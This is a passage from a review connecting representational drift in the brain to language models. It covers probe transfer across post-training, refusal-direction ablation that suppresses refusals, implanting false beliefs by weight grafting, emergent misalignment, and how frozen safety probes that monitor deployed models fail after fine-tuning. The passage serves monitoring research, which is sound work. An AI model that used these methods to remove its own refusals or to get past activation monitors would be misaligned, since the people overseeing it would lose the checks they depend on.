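where ri is the activity of input neuron i, y is the response of the readout neuron and η is the learning rate. The first term strengthens connections from inputs that are active when the readout neuron is active, and the second weakens all connections. If η = 1, each day's weights become y·ri/10. On the first day the response is 0.9, because nine of the ten active neurons have a weight of 0.1. The rule then gives all ten active neurons a weight of 0.09, including the new one, and the response on the next day is 0.81. The weights follow the drift, but the response shrinks by a tenth every day.

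Homeostatic control can restore the lost strength. A neuron that fires less than usual raises its gain g, which multiplies its total input:

Δg = κ(y₀ − ȳ).

Here y₀ is the target firing rate, ȳ is the recent average and κ sets the speed of the correction. The table shows the response to A when homeostasis has enough time each day to bring it back to 1, where possible.

| Day | Fixed weights | Hebbian learning only | Homeostasis only | Both |
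|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 1 |

Homeostasis alone maintains the response until the last original neuron drops out, because it can amplify a weak signal but cannot recruit new inputs. Together with Hebbian learning, it keeps the response at full strength even after the entire set of inputs has been replaced several times.

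But a neuron can keep the right average firing rate while losing its ability to tell inputs apart. Suppose a second input, B, also activates ten neurons, one of which it shares with A. After a day of drift, the readout neuron responds to A with 0.9 and to B with 0.1. Hebbian learning then also strengthens connections from the neurons that respond to B. If the overlap stays the same, the responses to A and B are 0.66 and 0.34 after five days and 0.55 and 0.45 after ten. The average of the two responses never changes, so controlling the average firing rate does not correct this loss.

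Controlling how much the firing rate varies would correct this error. After the first day, raising the threshold by 0.1 and multiplying what remains by 1.25 would return the responses to 1 and 0. This would not correct a neuron that had switched completely from A to B, because its average and variation would already be correct.

Feedback from other readout neurons can help to correct errors that a neuron could not detect from its own firing. If earlier learning has connected the readout neurons, their joint activity predicts what each one should do. The corrected response of neuron i is then

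yi* = (1 − α)yi + αŷi,

where ŷi is the prediction and α is the strength of the feedback. If drift has reduced a response to 0.4 but the other readout neurons predict 1, feedback with α = 0.5 raises it to 0.7. Hebbian learning then uses the corrected response to repair the weights.

Tracking still fails if the code changes too much between updates. If all ten neurons that respond to A were replaced at once, the readout neuron would not respond and would have nothing to learn from. Feedback also fails when the readout neurons make the same error, because their predictions then match the error and can't correct it. Haimerl and Machens point out that small errors at one stage may also grow as signals pass through later stages.

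The tracking rule also needs the input to recur, unless the brain replays its activity pattern, as Schoonover and colleagues suggested for odours.

The drifting area may be easier to track if its own plasticity preserves the relations between patterns. *Representational drift under spontaneous activity* simulated a network in which homeostatic plasticity adjusted only the connections from inhibitory to excitatory neurons. Individual responses drifted, but the geometry of the patterns changed only within limits. When the researchers randomly shuffled the plasticity, changes in the geometry accumulated.

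### Assemblies that exchange their neurons

Kossio, Goedeke and colleagues (2021) extended the idea in *Drifting assemblies for persistent memory*. In Rule and O'Leary's work, readout neurons follow a drifting population. In the 2021 model, the memory itself is a drifting assembly, a group of strongly connected neurons that tend to fire together. Noisy activity and random turnover of synapses cause the assemblies to exchange neurons until none of the original members remain, while Hebbian and homeostatic plasticity keep each assembly connected to the right inputs and outputs.

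The network's spontaneous activity drives this maintenance, so a memory can last without the animal encountering the original stimulus again. Whenever most of an assembly fires spontaneously, its new members can form connections with the rest of the assembly and with its output neurons. This could explain how the mice remembered a feared odour, if the piriform cortex reactivates such assemblies often enough.

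In a later spiking model, described in *Purely STDP-based assembly dynamics* (2023), drift depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of the synaptic changes. Assemblies kept the same neurons when the rate was low, but their membership changed completely when it was higher and all other settings were the same. Slow changes in spontaneous firing rates also caused drift by making assemblies overlap temporarily.

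An experimenter could identify an assembly over time by comparing its members at short intervals. With data from only the first and last days, the experimenter would find no shared neurons and could not tell which old assembly had become which new one. Output neurons that track an assembly through Hebbian learning also depend on this gradual change. The neurons that have stayed in the assembly activate the output neurons while the new members are firing, which strengthens the new members' connections to those outputs.

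### What drift might be for

None of these simulations shows that drift is useful. Researchers have proposed several benefits, and others think it has none.

Eppler and colleagues link drift to statistical learning, the automatic learning of regularities in the environment. Infants, for example, find the boundaries between words by learning which syllables tend to follow one another. Eppler and colleagues suggest that this learning never stops, even in a familiar environment. On this account, random synaptic changes distort the relations between activity patterns and continued exposure to the same regularities restores them, so the useful process is the learning that limits the drift.

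Their evidence includes recordings from mouse auditory cortex, where responses to 15 tones drifted but the similarities between them stayed largely the same. They also cite an experiment in which researchers destroyed selected neurons and the similarities recovered within days. When they modelled the auditory recordings, only a balance of Hebbian and random changes reproduced how correlations between neurons developed over time. The goggle experiment in visual cortex also suggests that the change is random but guided by experience.

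However, as in visual cortex, a large population may preserve similarities without any mechanism that protects them. Even entirely new random connections would roughly reproduce the similarities between the inputs. Learning is needed only to preserve relations that differ from those in the input, so a stronger test would use associations the animal has learned.

The relations between odours changed in the piriform recordings, which appears to contradict the theory. However, the mice smelled those odours only every eighth day and may have had little chance to relearn them. The theory predicts that the relations will last longer among odours that mice smell daily.

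Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, propose that drift moves a network towards better solutions. They trained an artificial network on a simple navigation task and kept training it after it performed well. Its activity slowly became sparser, with fewer units responding. Noise can produce this trend by gradually moving the network towards solutions that better tolerate small changes in the weights. In four sets of recordings from different laboratories, CA1 activity also became sparser and more informative about position as animals gained experience of the same environment.

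This is evidence that early drift is useful, but it does not explain why drift continues. Ratzon and colleagues expect the network to reach a steady state in which it wanders among equally good solutions. On the Stanford track, the map kept drifting after it had stopped becoming sparser.

*Stability through plasticity* makes a stronger claim for continued drift. In its model, a randomly drifting network spends most of its time in sparse states, where memories are more stable than in the states that learning first finds. Drift would then consolidate memories without making the synapses more stable. With enough coordination between synapses, new learning would not disturb old memories at all, but this holds only for networks with a single hidden layer that store fewer memories than they have input neurons.

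Aitken, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, found indirect evidence that drift reflects a search for robust solutions. They compared drift in mouse visual cortex with drift in image-recognition networks exposed to several kinds of noise. The closest match came from dropout, which switches off random units during training so that a network cannot depend too heavily on any one. In the mice, the most active neurons tended to become less active. Part of this decline may be a statistical effect, because neurons chosen for high activity on one day will usually be less active on another. The resemblance to dropout also doesn't show that drift has the same benefit.

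Drift could also record when something happened. In the simulation by Delamare and colleagues, the group of neurons representing a memory carried information about elapsed time only if its membership changed gradually. If a tenth of the group is replaced each day, 59% of the original neurons will remain after five days and 35% after ten, so the memory's age could be estimated from the overlap between the original and current groups. If the whole group were replaced every day, the overlap would be zero after both a day and a month.

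Any gradual drift contains information about when an event happened, whether or not the brain uses it. Supporters of the theory that the brain does use it would have to show that when drift slows down, animals misjudge when an event happened but still remember the event.

van der Veldt and colleagues argue that drift is a by-product of a brain that has to keep learning without losing what it knows. Synapses turn over, new learning changes shared connections, and further plasticity repairs the damage without restoring the original pattern. They cite evidence that drift slows with age, as synaptic turnover and plasticity do. Artificial networks that rehearse old tasks while learning new ones also drift, but van der Veldt and colleagues see no sign that the drift helps them remember.

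Under the by-product account, learning new tasks should speed up drift in old representations. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite a study of artificial networks that found this, but Elyasaf and colleagues found the opposite in the hippocampus. Their mice did not have to perform a task in the new environments, so van der Veldt and colleagues call for experiments in which animals learn tasks with measurable performance.

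A more direct test of whether drift is useful would be to slow it without impairing learning and look for deficits. Inhibiting the dentate gyrus slows drift in CA1, but any memory problem that followed could come from a poorer ability to distinguish similar experiences rather than from slower drift.

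## Concept directions through continued training and post-training

The simulated networks' outputs stayed correct because learning kept adjusting the readout as the activity drifted. In many artificial networks, the readout stays fixed while further training changes the layers below it. For example, image networks that learn one task after another often have a separate output layer for each task on top of shared hidden layers. Training on a second task changes the shared layers but not the first task's output layer. This usually lowers accuracy on the first task, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

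Accuracy on an earlier task could fall because the shared layers have lost the information, or because the old output layer no longer matches them. Davari and colleagues (2022) and Anthes and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these causes by comparing the old readout with one refitted after the later training. Suppose accuracy on the first task falls from 90% to 50%, and a refitted linear readout reaches 85%. Then 35 of the 40 lost points come from a misaligned readout, and five from information that a linear readout can no longer recover. Both groups concluded that misalignment accounts for much of the apparent forgetting. Users of the network still lose that accuracy unless they have labelled examples of the old task to refit the readout.

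The same problem arises when developers turn a base language model into an assistant. A researcher who has found a concept direction in the base model may want to use it in the assistant, but post-training has changed the weights throughout the network.

### Truth directions

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared directions for truth and refusal before and after post-training. The truth comparison used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, their fully post-trained "Instruct" versions, and a version of Llama that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

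They computed the truth direction t from short statements such as "The city of Paris is in France":

t = (average activation for true statements) − (average activation for false statements).

Du and colleagues took activations from the last input token, in layer 12 of Llama and layer 13 of Mistral. They used six sets of statements, on cities, Spanish words, inventors, animals, chemical elements and general science. They always computed the direction from five sets and tested it on the sixth, so a probe could not succeed by learning one topic.

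The directions from the base, SFT and Instruct models had high cosine similarity. The team then used t as the weights of a probe. The probe estimates the probability that a statement with activation h is true as σ(h·t), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The averages over the six sets for Llama were as follows.

| Model under test | Probe from the same model | Probe from the base model |
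|---|---|---|
| Base | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| SFT | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| Instruct | 92.7% | 93.2% |

The frozen probe did as well as the refitted one. On individual topics in the Instruct model, its accuracy ranged from 2.3 points below the refitted probe's to 3.8 points above. A frozen probe can be more accurate because the difference between two averages is a simple estimate, and neither probe had seen the test topic. Results for Mistral were similar, but the team dropped its SFT version because it did no better than guessing, so the test covers only models that handled the statements well.

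Accuracy shows that the information lies along the old direction, but not that the model still uses it. Du and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. They asked each model whether a statement was true, then added or subtracted t to reverse its answer. For false statements, they measured the effect as

(P′ − P)/(1 − P),

where P is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", and P′ is the same quantity after steering. If P is −0.9 and steering raises it to 0.81, the effect is 1.71/1.9 = 0.9, where 1 would be a complete reversal.

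The base model's direction worked about as well in Llama Instruct as Instruct's own direction. Its effects ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 across the six sets, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for Instruct's own, and the largest difference on any set was 0.04. Instruct's later layers therefore still respond to the direction much as the base model's do. Both the representation of truth and the network's readout of it seem to have changed little, at least for simple statements of fact.

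### Refusal directions

Assistants refuse many harmful requests that base models answer or continue. To find the refusal direction, Du and colleagues subtracted the average activation for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and at several token positions, and kept the direction that controlled refusals best.

To suppress refusal, they removed the part of each activation h that lies along the direction r:

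h′ = h − (r̂·h)r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. To induce refusal, they added r to the activations. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't". The table gives the share of 100 test prompts that each assistant refused.

| Assistant and prompts | No change | Own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, harmful, direction removed | 98% | 1% | 95% |
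| Gemma-2-9B, harmful, direction removed | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B, harmful, direction removed | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Llama, harmless, direction added | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, harmless, direction added | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B, harmless, direction added | 3% | 68% | 27% |

The base model's refusal direction mostly failed to transfer to the post-trained models, and in Llama its cosine similarity with their directions was very low. The clear exception is the small Qwen model, where removing the base model's direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%. At least one refusal direction therefore transferred well, although Du and colleagues count Qwen as confirming their conclusion.

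One likely reason for the difference between truth and refusal is that distinguishing true statements from false ones helps a base model predict internet text, whereas that text contains few examples of an assistant declining a request. The Llama base model refused only 21% of the harmful prompts, and removing its own refusal direction lowered this only to 17%. Adding the direction raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 59%. The direction can therefore trigger refusals in the base model, but the model's few refusals of harmful prompts hardly depend on it. The direction may partly reflect topic, since the harmful and harmless instructions also differ in subject.

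The comparison was also less direct than the one for truth. The Llama directions came from different token positions, the fourth from last in the base model and the last in Instruct, and the models received the prompts in different formats. These differences could explain part of the low similarity, but they can't explain all of the poor transfer, because the two Gemma directions came from the same layer and position and transfer still failed.

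The SFT model's direction worked much better in Llama Instruct. Removing it cut refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 36%, and adding it made the model refuse 98% of harmless ones. Meta and the researchers who made the SFT model had post-trained the same base model separately. The two rounds of post-training therefore produced refusal directions similar enough for one to work in the other model.

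Transfer also worked in reverse in earlier experiments by Kissane and colleagues, which Du and colleagues cite. A refusal direction from an assistant can make its base model refuse. Apparently, the base model's later layers can already turn this signal into a refusal, and post-training trains the earlier layers to produce it.

### Probes that transfer while answers change

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked whether post-training changes what a model represents or how the model turns that representation into an answer. The main task was to classify German texts as written by a person or an AI. Laubrock tested six base models from four developers, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions on 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

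A language model computes an activation vector at every token of its input, and each vector depends only on that token and earlier ones. In most of the prompts, the text came before the question, and the model produced its answer at the last token. Information about authorship therefore had to pass from the text's tokens to later tokens.

Laubrock scored both probes and answers with d′, a measure of sensitivity calculated from the AUC:

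d′ = √2 · z(AUC),

where z converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, an AUC of 0.76 gives 1, and an AUC of 0.92 gives 2. A negative d′ means that the order is reversed, so that human texts look more AI-written than AI texts do.

Refitted probes at the last token recovered authorship well, with median scores of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The models' answers were often near or below chance. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average. It fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons between a base and a final model, but in only eight did it fall with all three prompt wordings that Laubrock tried.

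To test probe transfer, Laubrock trained a probe on one version of a model, applied it to the other, and compared its score with that of a probe trained and tested on the same version. The average loss in score on text tokens was at most 0.15 at every depth. Many probes for the longer texts were already at their maximum score, so the test had little chance of failing. The chats are more informative, and the largest loss there was 0.16.

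These probes were not completely frozen, because Laubrock rescaled the activations of each version by their own averages and spreads. They would therefore miss a change that shifted all texts alike. Successful transfer at the text is also limited evidence that a concept was preserved. Both versions of a model read the same words, so a probe that relies on word choice could transfer even if post-training had changed much of the later processing. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 1.73 on the chats, better than the median probe.

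At the last token, frozen probes lost much more. In the upper third of the network, the average loss was between 0.7 and 1.9 for the authorship texts. Refitted probes still worked there, so most of the information had survived in a different form. But in four of the six model families, refitted probes did worse on at least one set of texts after post-training than before it, by up to 0.90, so some information had become harder to recover even with a new readout.

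One of Laubrock's other tasks fits the strict definition of drift better. Models judged whether statements about diverse facts were true. In OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published several stages of its training, post-training hardly changed performance (d′ rose from 1.79 to 1.84). The d′ of refitted probes also changed little, from 2.15 to 2.05. But probes fitted to one version and applied to another lost an average of 0.5 to 1.1 in d′ in the upper layers at the last token, across this and the other truth and review tasks. Activity had changed enough to make a frozen probe less accurate, but the model still performed about as well because training had changed the later layers along with the activity they take as input.

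Representational geometry also changed more at the last token than in the text. Laubrock compared the versions with linear CKA, which measures how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs and equals 1 if they differ only by a rotation. In the OLMo and Apertus models, CKA was at least 0.97 at the tokens of the text, whereas its median at the last token was between 0.65 and 0.85. The measure is biased upwards with only 238 texts and about 4,000 dimensions, so the contrast between positions is more informative than the values near 1. In the two Gemma 3 models, the median was only about 0.8 even in the text, but authorship probes transferred there as well. A frozen readout can still work after the geometry changes if its coding direction stays largely intact.

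### Exchanging layers and activations

Probes can locate information, but they can't show which change in the network altered an answer, so Laubrock combined parts of a base model with parts of its SFT version. The parts can be combined because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two networks still use similar coordinates.

In model stitching, the lower layers of one version feed directly into the upper layers of the other. On the textbook summaries, Apertus, an open Swiss model with 32 layers, had a d′ of 0.43 before SFT and −0.04 afterwards. A hybrid with the first eight layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT version scored 0.59, while the reverse combination scored −0.50. The weights that made the difference were therefore in the early layers, so post-training did more than change how the last layers produce an answer.

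Both hybrids fell outside the range of the two original models, so stitching creates some effects of its own. Stitching did little harm when Laubrock repeated it on the statements about diverse facts, but the models judged those statements well, and performance near chance is easier to disturb.

In activation patching, the researcher stores one version's activations on a prompt, then substitutes them at chosen tokens while running the other version on the same prompt. At layer 16, patching the tokens of the text changed almost nothing in either Apertus or OLMo 2, but patching the tokens after the text carried over the full difference between the versions. With the SFT version's activations at these later tokens, the Apertus base model fell from 0.43 to −0.42, and with the base model's activations there, the SFT version rose from −0.04 to 0.41.

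The representation of the text may still have played a part, because by layer 16 the later tokens have already taken information from it in the lower layers. When Laubrock patched those lower layers, activity at the text carried part of the change in Apertus, between 22% and 46% in one direction and between 30% and 64% in the other. In OLMo 2 it carried none at any layer. From layer 14 onwards, the difference was in the tokens after the text in both models.

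Laubrock, Minder and colleagues (2026) similarly found that much of what fine-tuning for chat adds is concentrated at the tokens that mark the start and end of each speaker's turn, which also lie between the user's text and the answer.

Du and colleagues studied factual knowledge by patching activations between base and post-trained models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that the old representations of facts remain usable after post-training but that new ones also develop.

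### Negated statements

Post-training improved the models' answers in a second task, which used public data. The models judged statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." To answer correctly, a model has to combine what it knows about the city with the word "not". The table shows d′ for refitted probes at the last token and for the models' answers. The highest possible d′ was 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Probe, post-trained | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
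|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Every base model carried the information almost perfectly, but four of the six did not use it properly. The two Gemma base models also rarely replied with "True" or "False", so their scores are less reliable. After post-training, those four models answered much better, although the refitted probes hardly changed.

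Laubrock found a clue to the original mistake by training a different probe on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applying it to the negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe put the negated statements in the wrong order, with scores of −1.28 and −1.43, as if it detected only whether the city and the country belonged together. After SFT, a probe trained the same way scored 0.69 and 3.05. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how the models represent negated statements relative to plain ones.

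Du and colleagues tested the transfer of truth directions on six datasets, none of them built from negated statements. Their result therefore shows only that post-training preserves a direction separating true from false plain statements. The same direction can still rank negated statements differently before and after an update.

Patching showed where the improvement came from. Laubrock expressed each effect as the share of the difference between the two versions that a patch carried over. On a subset of 100 pairs, the OLMo 2 base model scored 0.34 and the SFT version 3.09. When the base model received the SFT version's activations at the statement itself, in layer 12, its score rose to 2.59, so the share was

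(2.59 − 0.34)/(3.09 − 0.34) = 0.82.

The base model's upper layers could therefore use the new representation of the statement correctly, but had lacked a suitable input. Similarly, the base models in Kissane and colleagues' experiments could refuse once they received the assistant's refusal direction. The effect remained when the statement came before the question, so SFT had changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement even before the task appears in the prompt.

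In the other models, by contrast, activity at the statement carried at most 45% of the improvement in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. In the reverse test, giving post-trained Gemma 3 4B the base model's activity at the statement lowered its score from 3.42 to 0.09, so the new representation was necessary but not sufficient. In Gemma 3 12B, at a third of the network's depth, 90% of the improvement was in the instruction and question before the statement. In all four models, the improvement had reached the tokens after the statement by about the middle of the network.

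### What determines the new readout

The fine-tuning data may explain why answers about negation improved and answers about authorship got worse. In the data for OLMo 2, Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test this, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and in some versions added 1,994 judgments of whether news articles were written by a human or an AI.

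| Added judgments | Other news items | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | 0.03 | −0.21 |

Training with correct labels made the model almost perfect on news but worse than guessing on chats. At the tokens of the text, probes still transferred between the base and fine-tuned models with almost no loss. At the last token of newspaper segments, transferred probes lost 2.09 in the upper layers after training with correct labels, compared with 0.22 after training on the conversations alone.

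The model had learned to rely on features that distinguish AI-written news, but in chats these features indicate the wrong label. A probe trained on news in the original base model also ranked the chats in the wrong order. Its scores for individual chats correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the model trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with the answers of the model trained on random labels. A frozen probe from before the update could therefore predict the updated model's mistakes.

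This experiment doesn't prove that the original post-training made authorship judgments worse in the same way. Fine-tuning on the conversations alone did not reproduce the decline Laubrock found in the official SFT version, which its developers trained on about 940,000 conversations.

Post-training may also strengthen an existing representation. Laubrock cites a study by Heidari and colleagues (2026) that used the published checkpoints of one model to track how it represented whether it was being evaluated. The base model already had this representation, and SFT amplified it.

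### Truth probes in models that play a character

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether training a model to play historical characters changes its truth direction as well as what it asserts. A model that plays Charles Darwin, for example, may assert that light travels through the aether. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B on 300 in-character answers for each of 15 historical characters. They trained truth probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, first in the original model and then in each fine-tuned one.

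They compared this light training with two stronger kinds. The first, Open Character Training, teaches a model a written description of a character and then trains it on self-descriptions in the character's voice. The second fine-tunes a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, which makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The results below are for Llama.

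| Training | Cosine between old and new truth probes, layer 56 | Shift of false claims towards "true" | False claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light character training | 0.82 | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | 0.40 | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | about 0.58 | 0.28 | 56% |

In the third column, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. For the characters, the false claims are ones that people of their time believed. For emergent misalignment, the shift covers only statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities, while the share defended covers a wider range, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

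After light training, the model gave convincing answers in character but still represented the character's false beliefs as false. It usually withdrew the false claims when challenged. The two stronger kinds of training rotated the truth direction further and made the model defend more of them.

The angle of the rotation does not measure how far the model's beliefs changed. Open Character Training rotated the direction most, yet it moved false claims less than emergent misalignment did. Sturgeon and colleagues contrast a cosine of 0.58 after emergent misalignment with one of about 0.97 after light character training, but they measured the first at layer 56 and the second at layer 30. At layer 56, light training gave 0.82, so the contrast is smaller than it appears. Many different sets of weights can also separate true from false statements almost equally well, as in the parietal recordings.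 The cosine between two probes trained on different statements in the same model would provide a baseline.

After Open Character Training, refitted probes gave lower scores to modern truths that people of the character's time would have rejected, but the frozen probe did not. The trained models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did, which supports the refitted probes' result. Both kinds of probe showed a shift towards "true" for false beliefs that the character would have held.

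A frozen probe can also fail when the input format changes, even if the weights stay the same. Sturgeon and colleagues trained the original probe on plain text and applied it to new statements inside a chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking. Its AUC was 0.92 at layer 56, but it did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. The cosine of 0.97 at layer 30 also comes from probes trained on plain text. It is good evidence that the plain-text direction survived fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that the same direction would work in a conversation.

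### Carrying a change in weights to a later version

Steering changes a model's activations only while it runs, whereas a change in its weights is permanent. If the base model and the assistant share coordinates closely enough for a direction to transfer, a change in weights learned in one might also work in the other. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, tested this with invented documents that present false claims as fact. They trained a base model on the documents, recorded the change in its weights, Δ, and added it to the post-trained model:

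new weights = θpost + Δ,

where θpost stands for the weights of the post-trained model. They call this grafting, and compared it with training the post-trained model on the documents directly.

The graft worked without further post-training. In Qwen3-14B, the average belief that the invented companies and products in the documents were real rose from 25% to 98%, compared with 95% after direct training. Nutter and colleagues report that the same graft can be added to each later stage of post-training in OLMo 3. But behaviour transferred less completely. Llama 3.3 70B was scored out of 100 on how strongly it showed the behaviour described in the documents, and it scored 42.5 after grafting and 74.6 after direct training.

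The team also applied truth probes from the unmodified models, unchanged, to statements about whether people, companies and things exist. In Qwen3-14B, the probes' AUC for separating real entities from fictional ones was 0.84 before training, 0.75 after grafting and 0.65 after direct training. In Llama 3.3 70B, the AUC hardly fell, from 0.84 before training to 0.83 after grafting and 0.82 after direct training.

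The probe's score on Qwen may have fallen because the model's beliefs changed, rather than because the probe was misaligned. Training on the documents also made the models more likely to treat unrelated fiction as real. The probability that Qwen assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 25% after grafting and to 55% after direct training. Even a probe that still read the model's beliefs perfectly would then score worse against the facts. Testing the frozen probe only on statements that the model still judged correctly would help distinguish a misaligned probe from changed beliefs.

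Some of the loss was also reversible. When Nutter and colleagues trained the models further to hide the new behaviour in unrelated conversations, the AUC of the frozen probes rose to 0.83 in the grafted Qwen models and 0.75 in the directly trained ones. Damage to a frozen readout therefore does not always accumulate from one update to the next.

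## Frozen safety probes after a model is updated

Companies have begun to use probes to monitor language models that are open to the public. While a model processes a user's request, the probe reads the model's activations and flags the request if it seems harmful. This costs much less than having a second model read every conversation. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites research that informed the probes guarding Google's Gemini models against misuse.

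A deployed probe is a frozen readout. A developer fits its weights w and offset b to the activations r of one version of a model, chooses a threshold T, and flags a request when

w·r + b ≥ T.

When the developer later fine-tunes or replaces the model, r changes but w, b and T stay the same. Training adjusts the model's later layers along with r but not the probe, so the probe has no equivalent of compensating plasticity. Its failure is easy to miss because the model still answers normally.

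### Quantization and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two assistants, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Five of these were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it is cheaper to run. The other seven used LoRA, an inexpensive kind of fine-tuning that keeps each original weight matrix W and trains a small correction:

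W′ = W + BA.

B and A are narrow matrices, so the correction has few adjustable numbers. Duan trained one correction on general instructions, one on safe behaviour and one on removing personal information from text. Duan tested each one both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. The last update, QLoRA, was a safety correction trained on top of a quantized model.

The probes covered four monitoring tasks at six layers, with five probes per layer trained on different samples. Each combination of model, task, update, layer and sample is a cell. Three of the quantized versions were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 of the 2,880 planned cells.

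| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five kinds) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan suggests that quantization does little harm to frozen probes because it is meant to preserve the model's outputs, which often keeps the activations nearly the same too. Fine-tuning does not have to preserve the outputs.

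The percentages for fine-tuning are less precise than the number of cells suggests. All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight trained corrections, four for each model. A correction computes the same function whether it is kept separate or merged, so the second and third rows nearly repeat the same measurement. The paper's confidence intervals are calculated as if every cell were independent, so they are too narrow, but the gap between quantization and fine-tuning is too large for this to explain.

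### Differences between monitoring tasks

The results also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. The table combines all 12 updates.

| Task | Median AUC before | Median change | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
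| Safe and unsafe prompts from XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

XSTest is a public set of 450 prompts in which the safe ones contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?"

Duan suggests that personal information is a fine detail of a text, and that such details may lie along directions in which activity varies little, so fine-tuning displaces them easily. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the models to handle personal information differently. The personal-information probes were the weakest before the updates, so they needed the smallest drop to reach 0.70.

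The paper calls the XSTest probe a monitor of refusal, and concludes from its stability that retraining a behaviour need not make a monitor of that behaviour less accurate. This conclusion is too strong. The probe's labels record whether a prompt is safe, not whether the model refuses it, so the probe could stay accurate even if the model's refusals changed completely.

Some failures were predictable before the update. Duan trained statistical models to predict the change in a probe's AUC from features such as its layer, its original AUC and the distance between the two classes. For an unseen kind of update, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. For an unseen language model, the advantage almost disappeared (0.67 compared with 0.64), although two language models are too few to learn much about such differences.

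### Refitting and realigning a probe

The updated model's activations still contained most of the information that the frozen probe missed. In 42 cells, Duan trained a new probe on these activations, and it recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. For example, if a frozen probe had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, a refitted one would typically have reached about 0.898.

Refitting requires labelled examples, so Duan also tried a repair that doesn't. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of the model, fitted a map A from the new activations r′ to the old ones, and applied the original probe to Ar′. Gallego and colleagues aligned motor cortex recordings in a similar way, although they needed labels.

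Duan tested this on 216 cells. The probe did not need repair in 105 of them, and the map repaired all of the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. This criterion is lenient, since a probe that has fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 is already above 0.70 before repair.

The AUCs are better evidence. Probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and probes for harmful requests returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. These are the best label-free results in each case, so they may slightly overstate the recovery. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so a map's flexibility alone does not explain the recovery.

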